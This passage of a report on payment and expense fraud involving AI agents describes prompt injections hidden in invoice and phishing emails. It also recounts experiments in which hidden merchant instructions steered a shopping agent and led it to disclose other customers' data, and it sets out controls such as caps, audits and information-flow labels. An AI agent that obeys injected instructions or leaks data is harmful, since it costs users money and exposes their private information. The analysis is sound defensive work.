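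About 96% of the matches came from one group of senders offering business loans and credit. In the messages that Microsoft examined, the senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word might miss it. The messages contained no instructions for a model. Like the blurred logos on phishing pages described earlier, the invisible characters were meant only to evade a classifier. They weren't very effective against Microsoft, whose other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages.

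*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported in June that almost all the prompt injections Sublime Security was seeing were attempts to get a harmless verdict from security software. In a typical case, according to Sublime, the attacker hides the text of an unrelated newsletter in a phishing email to make the whole message look harmless. A Sublime engineer told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but thought it could.

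Attacks on assistants are also appearing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. These reports all come from companies that sell email protection and have a commercial interest in new threats, so their admission that most of the observed injections were aimed at filters is more credible.

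### Injection compared with a plain forgery

A criminal can send the same false invoice without the hidden instruction, and many do. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in early August. The emails asked accounts payable departments for nearly $50,000 each, using a fake chief executive, a fake supplier and a fake conversation between the two. The campaign targeted human readers, as invoice fraud did long before language models.

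Adding a hidden instruction to such an email takes almost no effort, but it may make the email easier to catch. The invisible characters that can hide an instruction are so rare in ordinary mail that Microsoft recommends treating them as a warning sign. Its first detection rule raised false alarms mainly over the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 plain emails, of which 500 get through the filters and one leads to a payment. Suppose only 250 get through if the emails contain a hidden instruction. A fifth of the recipients have an agent that acts on email, the instruction works on 3% of those agents, and accounts payable pays 5% of the invoices those agents forward. The instruction then raises each delivered email's chance of payment by 0.20 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.03 percentage points. If the agent can pay without approval,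 the 5% becomes 100% and the increase is 0.6 percentage points.

| Email | Delivered | Chance of payment | Expected payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forgery | 500 | 0.20% | 1 |
| Hidden instruction, agent can forward | 250 | 0.23% | 0.6 |
| Hidden instruction, agent can pay | 250 | 0.80% | 2 |

These rates are all guesses, but the comparison probably holds for other rates too. While agents can only sort and forward mail, a hidden instruction may lose the criminal more payments than it gains. Once many agents can make payments, the instruction becomes worth including, even if the models are no easier to fool.

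Injection and forgery also overlap more than their names suggest. The Copilot demonstration relied largely on a false account number, and the deception in the *Journal*'s newsroom relied entirely on forged minutes. An agent that reads a forged letter about new bank details and updates the supplier record has followed its instructions correctly, but has acted on false information. A filter that looks for commands won't catch the letter, because it contains none. No model can tell it from a real letter with the same words, so the firm has to confirm the change with the supplier through a contact it already knew.

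An insider, like the employee who dined with a brother, can simply lie, so prompt injection is most useful to outsiders who have no invoice that would pass and no insider to help them.

### Valid signatures on a manipulated purchase

Payment companies have long used digital signatures to protect transactions from tampering. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) extends the idea to purchases by agents, splitting each purchase into three signed records called mandates. The first describes what the user wants, the second lists the cart's contents and price, and the third authorises the payment. If anyone changes the cart after the user signs it, the signature no longer matches and the merchant's software refuses the transaction.

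Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested what happens before the signature. They built a shopping system that followed the protocol, using four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and asked it each time for outdoor basketball shoes. A dishonest merchant could write only the description of its own product. In ten trials with honest descriptions, the system never put an irrelevant product first. When the description contained a hidden instruction, the merchant's product came first in all ten trials. In six of them, the product clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, it partly fitted the request, so its ranking was harder to attribute to the hidden instruction.

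Every signature remained valid because nobody had altered anything after signing. The signatures proved that the merchant received the cart the user approved, but not that the agent had chosen the product for the user's reasons.

In another ten trials, a malicious user typed requests for other customers' stored data. The system disclosed such data twice and made partial attempts three more times. In one failure, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else and retrieved that person's data without checking again. A signature on the later payment would not have helped, because the protocol left the model to decide whether to retrieve the data.

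These are small experiments on an older model. With ten trials, a success rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and a success rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The main test also measured the ranking, not completed purchases. In this version of the protocol, the user has to approve the cart and could refuse the wrong shoes. A firm that lets an agent buy within preset limits would lose this check.

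At the invented firm, the equivalent would be a signed approval to pay $8,000 for the chairs into a stranger's account. The signature would protect the stranger's account number from later changes. The bank would see a properly authorised order from the firm, as it does when an ordinary payment file contains a false claim.

### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish the results of injection tests, and they usually distinguish direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. In indirect injection, which includes invoice attacks, the model reads the instruction in an email, a web page or another document.

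OpenAI reported on October 7 that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About one in 10,000 direct attacks therefore succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks, which arrive in outside documents.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. The table gives older figures for two of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the Opus 4.5 results on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation.

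| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating software on a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating software on a screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
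| Opus 4.6 | Operating software on a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% in 100. The measured figures are lower, especially for 100 attempts. Evidently, attacks almost always fail on some tasks but succeed on others after a few attempts. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for a particular accounts agent, whose tasks might be in either group. The agent's owner would have to test it with the tools and documents it uses.

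Newer models resist injection better. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for ones that work, as a criminal would.

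Whether a rate of one in 35 is low enough depends on how much the agent is allowed to pay. With the illustrative values from the first section, an attacker whose injection has a 2.87% chance of success has an expected loss of about $22 on a $150 claim and an expected gain of $103 on a $5,000 invoice. The break-even amount is about $1,000. It falls to about $250 for an outsider who can send another email after a failure, because that person loses almost nothing if stopped.

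## Controls that limit the loss

A firm can limit its losses without improving the model. A wrong verdict costs little or nothing if the card issuer's records contradict the claim, or if the software can't pay more than $200 without a person's approval. These controls keep working after an attacker has learned how the model scores claims, because they don't use the score.

### Independent records

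Each independent record covers only certain facts, so the firm needs one that bears on the fact a fraudster would lie about.

| Record | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer's feed | Invented purchases and inflated totals | A real purchase with a false purpose, such as the dinner with the brother |
| Purchase order and delivery record | Invoices for goods that nobody ordered or received | Orders that a dishonest employee created, vague services, a real invoice with a changed bank account |
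| Call to the supplier on a known number | Forged letters and emails about new bank details | Overcharging by the real supplier, or an accomplice who works there |
| Bank's account-name check | A payment to an account in somebody else's name | An employee's own account, or one that a fraudster opened in the name on the invoice |

Suppose 30 of the 60 illegitimate claims that the example firm pays each month are for invented or inflated purchases. Comparing claims with the company-card feed could save up to $4,500 a month, but only if a person reviews claims that have no card record. Otherwise, the same employees can say they paid with their own cards, which the feed doesn't cover.

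Requiring a matching purchase order would have exposed the $88,000 invoices that Sublime Security observed, provided that nobody at the target firm had ordered anything. This check doesn't help when a criminal copies a real supplier's invoice and changes only the account number, because the order, delivery and amount all match. To catch that fraud, the firm can telephone the supplier before changing any bank details. It should use a number from an older record, since a forged letter may include a forged number. An agent that can edit supplier records could change the telephone number one week and the bank account the next, so the firm should protect both fields.

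Banks can do part of this work by checking payees' names. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the European check for transfers in euro. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name fits the account, and the answer is "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". The European Payments Council (EPC, 2026) counted 2,768 payment providers in the scheme in April. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reported 57.4 million checks in the first five months of its own service. Britain has had a similar check since 2020. According to Pay.UK's *Verification of Payee implementation*, it covers more than 99% of the organisations that initiate Faster Payments, the country's instant transfers.

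A warning is weak evidence of fraud as long as many honest payments also trigger one. ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector* reports that 60% of transfers in Luxembourg returned a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while the check wasn't possible for the other 7%. France had similar results in its first month. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports a full or partial match for 80% of 180 million transactions.

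Suppose the invented firm also pays 1,000 invoices a month, one of them to a fraudster's account. If 14% of the honest payments return "no match", the staff get about 141 warnings, only one of which is for the fraudulent payment. KIR's *Poles see VoP as additional protection against transfer errors and fraud* explains that a warning doesn't block the transfer, and the payer still decides whether to send it.

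The firm can improve these odds by correcting the names in its supplier list, because the results depend largely on how accurately payers have recorded them. After that, a "no match" for a supplier that matched last month is a much stronger sign of fraud. The firm also has to make sure that the check takes place. In *Verification of Payee*, KPMG describes the check as opt-in for firms making batch payments, such as a weekly payment run, and expects more of them to opt in.

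### Caps, delays and separate identities

A cap on what an agent can pay without a person's approval limits the loss even after every check has failed. For an injection with a 2.87% chance of success, the attacker's break-even amount was about $1,000, or $250 for an outsider who can send another email. On those numbers, an agent with a $200 cap is a poor target.

A cap on each claim encourages people to split large claims into small ones. The employee in AppZen's data who submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50 asked for about $2,200 in total. If those claims had all come in one month, a monthly cap of $500 on each person's automatic payments would have sent about 35 of them to a reviewer.

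To apply a cap to outsiders, the firm has to decide what counts as one person. Jaklitsch used many names, so a cap per name would hardly have slowed him, but at least 18 of his debit cards went to one apartment. A cap per bank account, address or telephone number is harder to evade with stolen names.

When a supplier's bank details change, the firm can hold the first payment to the new account for ten days and immediately notify the supplier's old contact. This gives the real supplier time to object, but it fails if the fraudster controls the supplier's mailbox. At 8% annual interest, a ten-day delay on $8,000 costs the supplier about $18. Fraudsters try to make waiting look more expensive, for example by offering an expiring $8,800 discount in the $88,000 emails.

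Agents need separate identities for the same reason that clerks need separate duties. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI able to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can concentrate a company's financial controls in one identity. If the agent that enters invoices has its own login without permission to approve them, the accounting software will block any approval it attempts, no matter what the agent has read.

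Separate logins don't protect against wording that fools every agent running on the same model. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the approver only the purchase order, the delivery record and the extracted total, without the invoice's text. Ordinary code can then make the payment, using the approved amount and the account in the supplier record.

### Batches with several approved versions

An agent can make wrong payments even if the firm has approved each one individually. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied batches that a payer approves in advance and leaves to an agent. Its example batch has payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Each payout has an original recipient and one approved alternative, and at most one payout may go to its alternative.

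Suppose the firm later decides to change the recipient of the 12 units, but the payment system can't yet verify that decision. An attacker who has taken over the agent can mix payments from different versions of the batch, each with a valid signature.

The firm could cap the total paid to alternative recipients, but the cap would have to be at least 12 units to allow the firm's own correction. The attacker could then send 12 units to the outdated recipient and all three payouts of 4 units to alternative recipients, misdirecting all 24 units. ActWithin instead limits the number of payments to alternative recipients, here to one. The attacker can then misdirect only the 12 units and one payout of 4, for a total of 16.

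No control that uses the same information can guarantee a smaller loss. If the firm had decided to change only the second payout, the correct batch would have included exactly the two payments the attacker wants. The payment system can't determine which decision the firm made, so a rule that blocked those payments would also block a legitimate batch.

If a rule lets at most q of n recipients change and the amounts stay the same, the amount sent to wrong recipients can't exceed the sum of the 2q largest payments. Zheng and colleagues also proved a version of this limit for when the amounts change. They assume that the payer lists the approved alternatives correctly, that one trusted system counts every payment, and that the attacker can't forge signatures. The money therefore goes to accounts on the approved list, so a thief profits only by controlling one of them. The attacker can also use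 up the permitted changes before the honest payment arrives, so the rule limits wrong payments but doesn't ensure that the right ones are made.

The researchers measured the benefit by calculating worst cases for batches that combined existing payment amounts with invented recipients. The table shows how much less money could be misdirected than under the tightest workable cap on the amount.

| Source of the amounts | Payments per batch | Recipients that may change | Reduction in worst-case wrong payments |
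|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bank transactions | 16–64 | A quarter | 16.2–16.9% |
| Controlled payment scenarios, regrouped | 16–64 | A quarter | 10.1–12.5% |
| Controlled payment scenarios, original batches | Varied | One | 2.7% |
| Simulated bank transactions | 64 | One | 1.3% |

The example with 12, 4, 4 and 4 units shows a reduction of one third, the largest possible for four payments with one change. Once half the recipients may change, the two limits give the same result. The researchers ran both limits in MetaMask's software for delegating payments, in a local test with eight payments. Both limits allowed all 37 legitimate versions, and the count limit reduced the worst case by 13.7%.

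Zheng and colleagues call the study exploratory because they tried more settings after earlier results showed small gains. A firm can also set the same count limit by hand. If a payment can wait until the system verifies the current version, the firm can reduce the wrong amount to zero, which is far better than either limit achieves.

### Keeping outside text away from the payment tool

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, present a control for agents that read outside documents. It uses information-flow control, in which software labels information and restricts what an agent may do after reading it. Each label consists of R, the set of people who may see the information, and t, how far the firm trusts it. When an agent with the label (R, t) reads something labelled (R′, t′), its new label is

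(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

When the agent reads something, its label is combined with the label of what it read. The combined label allows only the readers that both labels allow and takes the lower of the two trust levels. After reading a stranger's email, the agent is labeled "suspicious", and reading trusted documents can't undo that. If the payment tool requires a trusted agent, software outside the model blocks the payment, even if the email has caused the model to attempt it.

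Applied strictly, this rule would stop an accounts payable agent after its first invoice. APPA therefore lets a temporary copy of the agent read the document and return only fields in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a closed list, so the main agent never receives the text. An authorised person or program can also approve one exact action. In the paper's example, a support agent needs a manager's approval to refund a customer and can't reuse it for another refund.

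A fixed format doesn't prevent false values. A hidden instruction could make the copy return $8,000 for the chairs instead of $7,200, or return a fraudster's account number, which has the same format as the supplier's. Kravchenko and colleagues leave the firm to decide which returned values to trust. An accounts department could compare the total with the order and delivery record and take the account number from its own files.

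The researchers tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks with attacks on agents, and on 20 longer office workflows. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. In comparison runs without effective restrictions, attacks succeeded 30% to 69% of the time.

Protected agents completed 64–77% of the AgentThreatBench runs and 87–91% of the office runs. Unrestricted agents completed 90–92.5% of the office runs, so the protection reduced completion there only slightly. But when the researchers removed the recovery plans for one model, its completion rate fell to 35%, which shows how much work a strict refusal can block.

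Zero successes in 1,320 runs would put the true rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent, but they repeated the same 44 tasks, so the evidence is weaker. The guarantees also depend on accurate rules for each tool. If a firm wrongly labels supplier emails as trusted, APPA will let the agent act on them.

### Random audits

An audit can expose a lie that no automatic check would find, for example if the auditor telephones the client who supposedly came to dinner. Audits also deter people who expect them. In the profit formula, q is the chance that someone exposes a paid claim. The expected profit disappears when q reaches

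(pG − (1 − p)S − C) / (p(G + F))

Suppose a false claim passes with probability p = 0.95 and brings in G = $90. Preparing it costs C = $1, exposure costs the claimant F = $5,000, and a stopped claim costs nothing (S = 0). The claimant breaks even on average when the share of paid false claims exposed is 84.50 / 4,835.50, or about 1.75%. If every audit of a false claim exposes it, the firm has to audit one paid claim in 57 to reach that rate.

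| Case | Audit rate that removes the expected profit |
|---|---|
| Employee, $90 claim, $5,000 sanction | 1.75% |
| Same, but audits expose only half of the lies | 3.5% |
| Same as the first case, but the claim is for $5,000 | 50% |
| Outsider under a false identity, $90 claim, no sanction | 99% |

The outsider's figure assumes that the firm gets the $90 back. If the money is gone before the audit, even auditing every payment won't remove the outsider's profit. Audits after payment are therefore better suited to fraud by employees, whom the firm can find and punish, while a stranger's invoice needs to be checked before the firm pays it.

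Even an audit rate high enough to make the expected profit from fraud negative misses many repeat offenders. At 2%, someone with 20 paid false claims has only a 33% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.98²⁰). The other two-thirds would keep about $1,780 and might conclude that nobody checks. Announcing the audit rate should help.

Reopening old claims after a fraud is exposed also strengthens the deterrent. An employee with 50 paid false claims of $90 each would stand to lose another $4,500, so the audit rate needed to deter the next claim falls from 1.75% to 0.93%.

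*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) shows which claims to audit when the budget is limited. In its model, an agency scores people using what it already knows about them and what they report, then grants a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold. It audits a limited number of people, and anyone it catches lying loses the benefit and pays a fine.

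Under the best policy, everyone who could have gained by lying has the same chance of being audited. The exceptions are reports that must be true, which need no audit, and obviously false reports, which always get one. All other lies are equally easy to tell, so if the agency audited some types of report less often, liars would choose those. Estornell and colleagues also proved that without audits, the only way to remove the incentive to lie is to ignore all self-reported information.

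Suppose the invented firm can afford 300 audits a month. If it spreads them over all 17,000 automatic payments, it audits 1.76% of them. If independent records alone would have justified 7,000 of those payments, the firm can audit only the other 10,000, at a rate of 3%. Auditing all of these at the same rate is best in a model where every lie brings the same gain. But a $5,000 claim needs a much higher rate than a $90 one, so a firm should audit large claims more often and use equal rates only for claims of similar size.

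### Sudden clusters among approved claims

Monitoring compares approved claims with each other. It can reveal that 40 people have filed almost the same claim, which an auditor who examines one claim at a time may not notice. Hido and Tatsubori's method measures the growth of each group of similar claims, but a firm can start with simple counts.

Suppose a certain type of claim normally arrives 20 times a week. If the claims are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, and reaches 34 by chance in 0.27% of weeks. A firm that monitors 500 such claim types and sets the alarm at 34 would get about 1.3 false alarms a week.

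If fraudsters add 20 claims a week, the chance of an alarm in the first week is about 85%. If they add only five, the chance is about 5% each week, so the fraud would last 20 weeks on average and, at $150 per claim, cost the firm $15,000. A lower alarm threshold would shorten that time but cause more false alarms.

Outsiders are easier to detect if the firm groups claims by something they have to reuse, such as the bank account that receives the money, rather than by the restaurant or date, which they can vary. Five extra claims a week are hard to notice among 20 similar dinners but obvious in an account that normally receives one payment a month. Employees who follow the same fraud manual each have their own account, so the firm still has to compare the claims themselves.

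After an alarm, the firm can suspend automatic approval for that group until a person has examined it. Honest claimants wait a few days longer, but the firm doesn't have to refuse them. If the cluster began when the firm introduced a new model version or exemption rule, that change may be the cause.

Real cases offer some support for audits and monitoring. In ACFE's 2026 data, organisations with surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and detected the fraud in 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for those without. Organisations with data monitoring had a median loss of $70,000 and detected the fraud in 9 months, compared with $150,000 and 16 months for those without.

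The controls may not have caused these differences. Employee support programmes were associated with a 36% lower median loss, although they aren't designed to find false claims. Organisations that offer them may be better run. Size is a less likely explanation, because the median loss was nearly the same in organisations with fewer than 100 employees ($126,000) and those with at least 10,000 ($123,000).

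### Should the model itself be robust?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper from 2025, argue that most firms don't need a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily subvert. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, v the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only if

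z < A × v

For example, if the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate, not counting the extra cost of training it.

Some errors in payment systems cost much more than others, which can make a robust model more worthwhile. In an earlier example, ten of the invented firm's 20,000 monthly claims were adversarial perturbations, and it paid nine of them. Under the formula, a robust model would be worth using only if it made fewer than nine extra errors a month. But stopping those nine claims would save $1,350, while wrongly holding a legitimate claim costs only $2 of a reviewer's time. If all the extra errors were wrongly held claims, the firm could accept up to 675 a month.

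Training might then use up the saving. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. If an ordinary model cost $40 to train, a robust one would cost $4,000 to over $40,000. A firm that retrained every quarter would save $4,050 between versions, so it would barely break even if training cost $4,000. These multiples come from work on image classifiers and could be lower for a model with a dozen fields.

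The cheaper measures they recommend include restricting who can submit inputs, adding rules outside the model, retraining so that a discovered weakness stops working, and auditing random predictions. Audits also give a rough estimate of v. If 300 audits find no attacks, v could still be as high as about 1%, far above the 0.05% in the example.

Raff and colleagues suggest protecting against poisoning with a cryptographic signature for each training example and its label, which would reveal later tampering. The signature wouldn't help if the firm itself had paid a false claim and recorded it as legitimate, because the wrong label would have a valid signature.

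Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and commercially successful suppliers of models that other companies use. Robustness also matters more when attackers can study a copy of the model, as with Cylance's antivirus software. The invented firm is probably outside these groups, but a company that sells expense software to thousands of employers may belong to one, because one method of fooling its model could work at every customer. The researchers also expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option if firms improve only their ordinary security.

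Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They found that research often assumes attackers can alter more training data or make more queries than real systems allow. But the conditions for all six types of attack they studied, including evasion and poisoning, existed in practice. Some attacks need little data or few queries, so they conclude that firms need protection.

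Many security researchers also accept a defence only if it withstands the strongest attacker, one who knows exactly how it works. Grosse and colleagues describe an arms race over hidden backdoors in models, in which researchers repeatedly broke proposed defences. The choice of attacker can change how well a defence performs. The Milan countermeasure, for example, usually worked better against a thief who knew nothing about the detector than against one who knew everything about it.

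These positions are compatible, because Raff and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether to pay for robustness, while the demand for a strong attacker is about how to test a defence. A firm can reasonably use an ordinary model and still test the whole workflow against someone who knows all its rules. A secret list of merchants whose claims always pass would fail that test. A cap would still limit the loss, and a known audit rate probably deters more people than a secret one.

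### What the controls cost

The table estimates the invented firm's monthly costs, assuming staff cost $40 an hour and handle 1,000 invoices and 20 changes to suppliers' bank details a month. The workloads are guesses, except for Luxembourg's 14%.

| Control | Work for staff | Cost | Legitimate payments delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card feed | 340 mismatches, 3 minutes each | $680 | 340 |
| Three-way match | 50 mismatches, 30 minutes each | $1,000 | 50 |
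| Calls about new bank details | 20 calls, 15 minutes each | $200 | 20 |
| Account-name check | 140 warnings, 10 minutes each | $930 | 140 |
| Cap per person | 500 claims above the cap, 3 minutes each | $1,000 | 500 |
| Random audits of 1.75% | 298 audits, 30 minutes each | $5,960 | None |
| Cluster alarms | 6 alarms, 2 hours each | $480 | About 200 |

The card feed, caps, audits and cluster alarms would cost $8,120 a month to protect against $9,000 of false expense claims, so they would have to prevent 90% of the loss to pay for themselves. Without the audits, the controls would cost $2,160 and need to prevent only 24%. A firm could start with those three controls and run fewer audits, mainly to find out what the other controls miss. The full audit rate becomes easier to justify if claimants learn which false claims get through and the losses grow.

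Having a person approve agents' actions adds to these costs. If the approver spent three minutes on each of the 1,000 invoices, the work would take 50 hours and cost $2,000 a month. It would also be repetitive, so the approver might start accepting everything. Requiring approval only for new suppliers, changed bank details and large amounts would leave more time for the cases that matter.

These controls also harm honest employees. The card feed, the cap and the cluster alarms together delay about 1,040 legitimate expense claims a month. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of them, about ten employees lose $150 each, and the firm records the roughly $1,500 as a saving. If auditors wrongly find a lie in 1% of the 298 audits, about three honest people a month also face a $5,000 sanction. The firm therefore needs an appeal procedure, which takes more staff time.

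Savings from different controls can't simply be added. A card feed and a random audit may both catch the same invented dinner, and adding their savings would count it twice. The card feed, the cap and the cluster alarm may also all miss a real dinner with an employee's brother that was claimed as a business expense.
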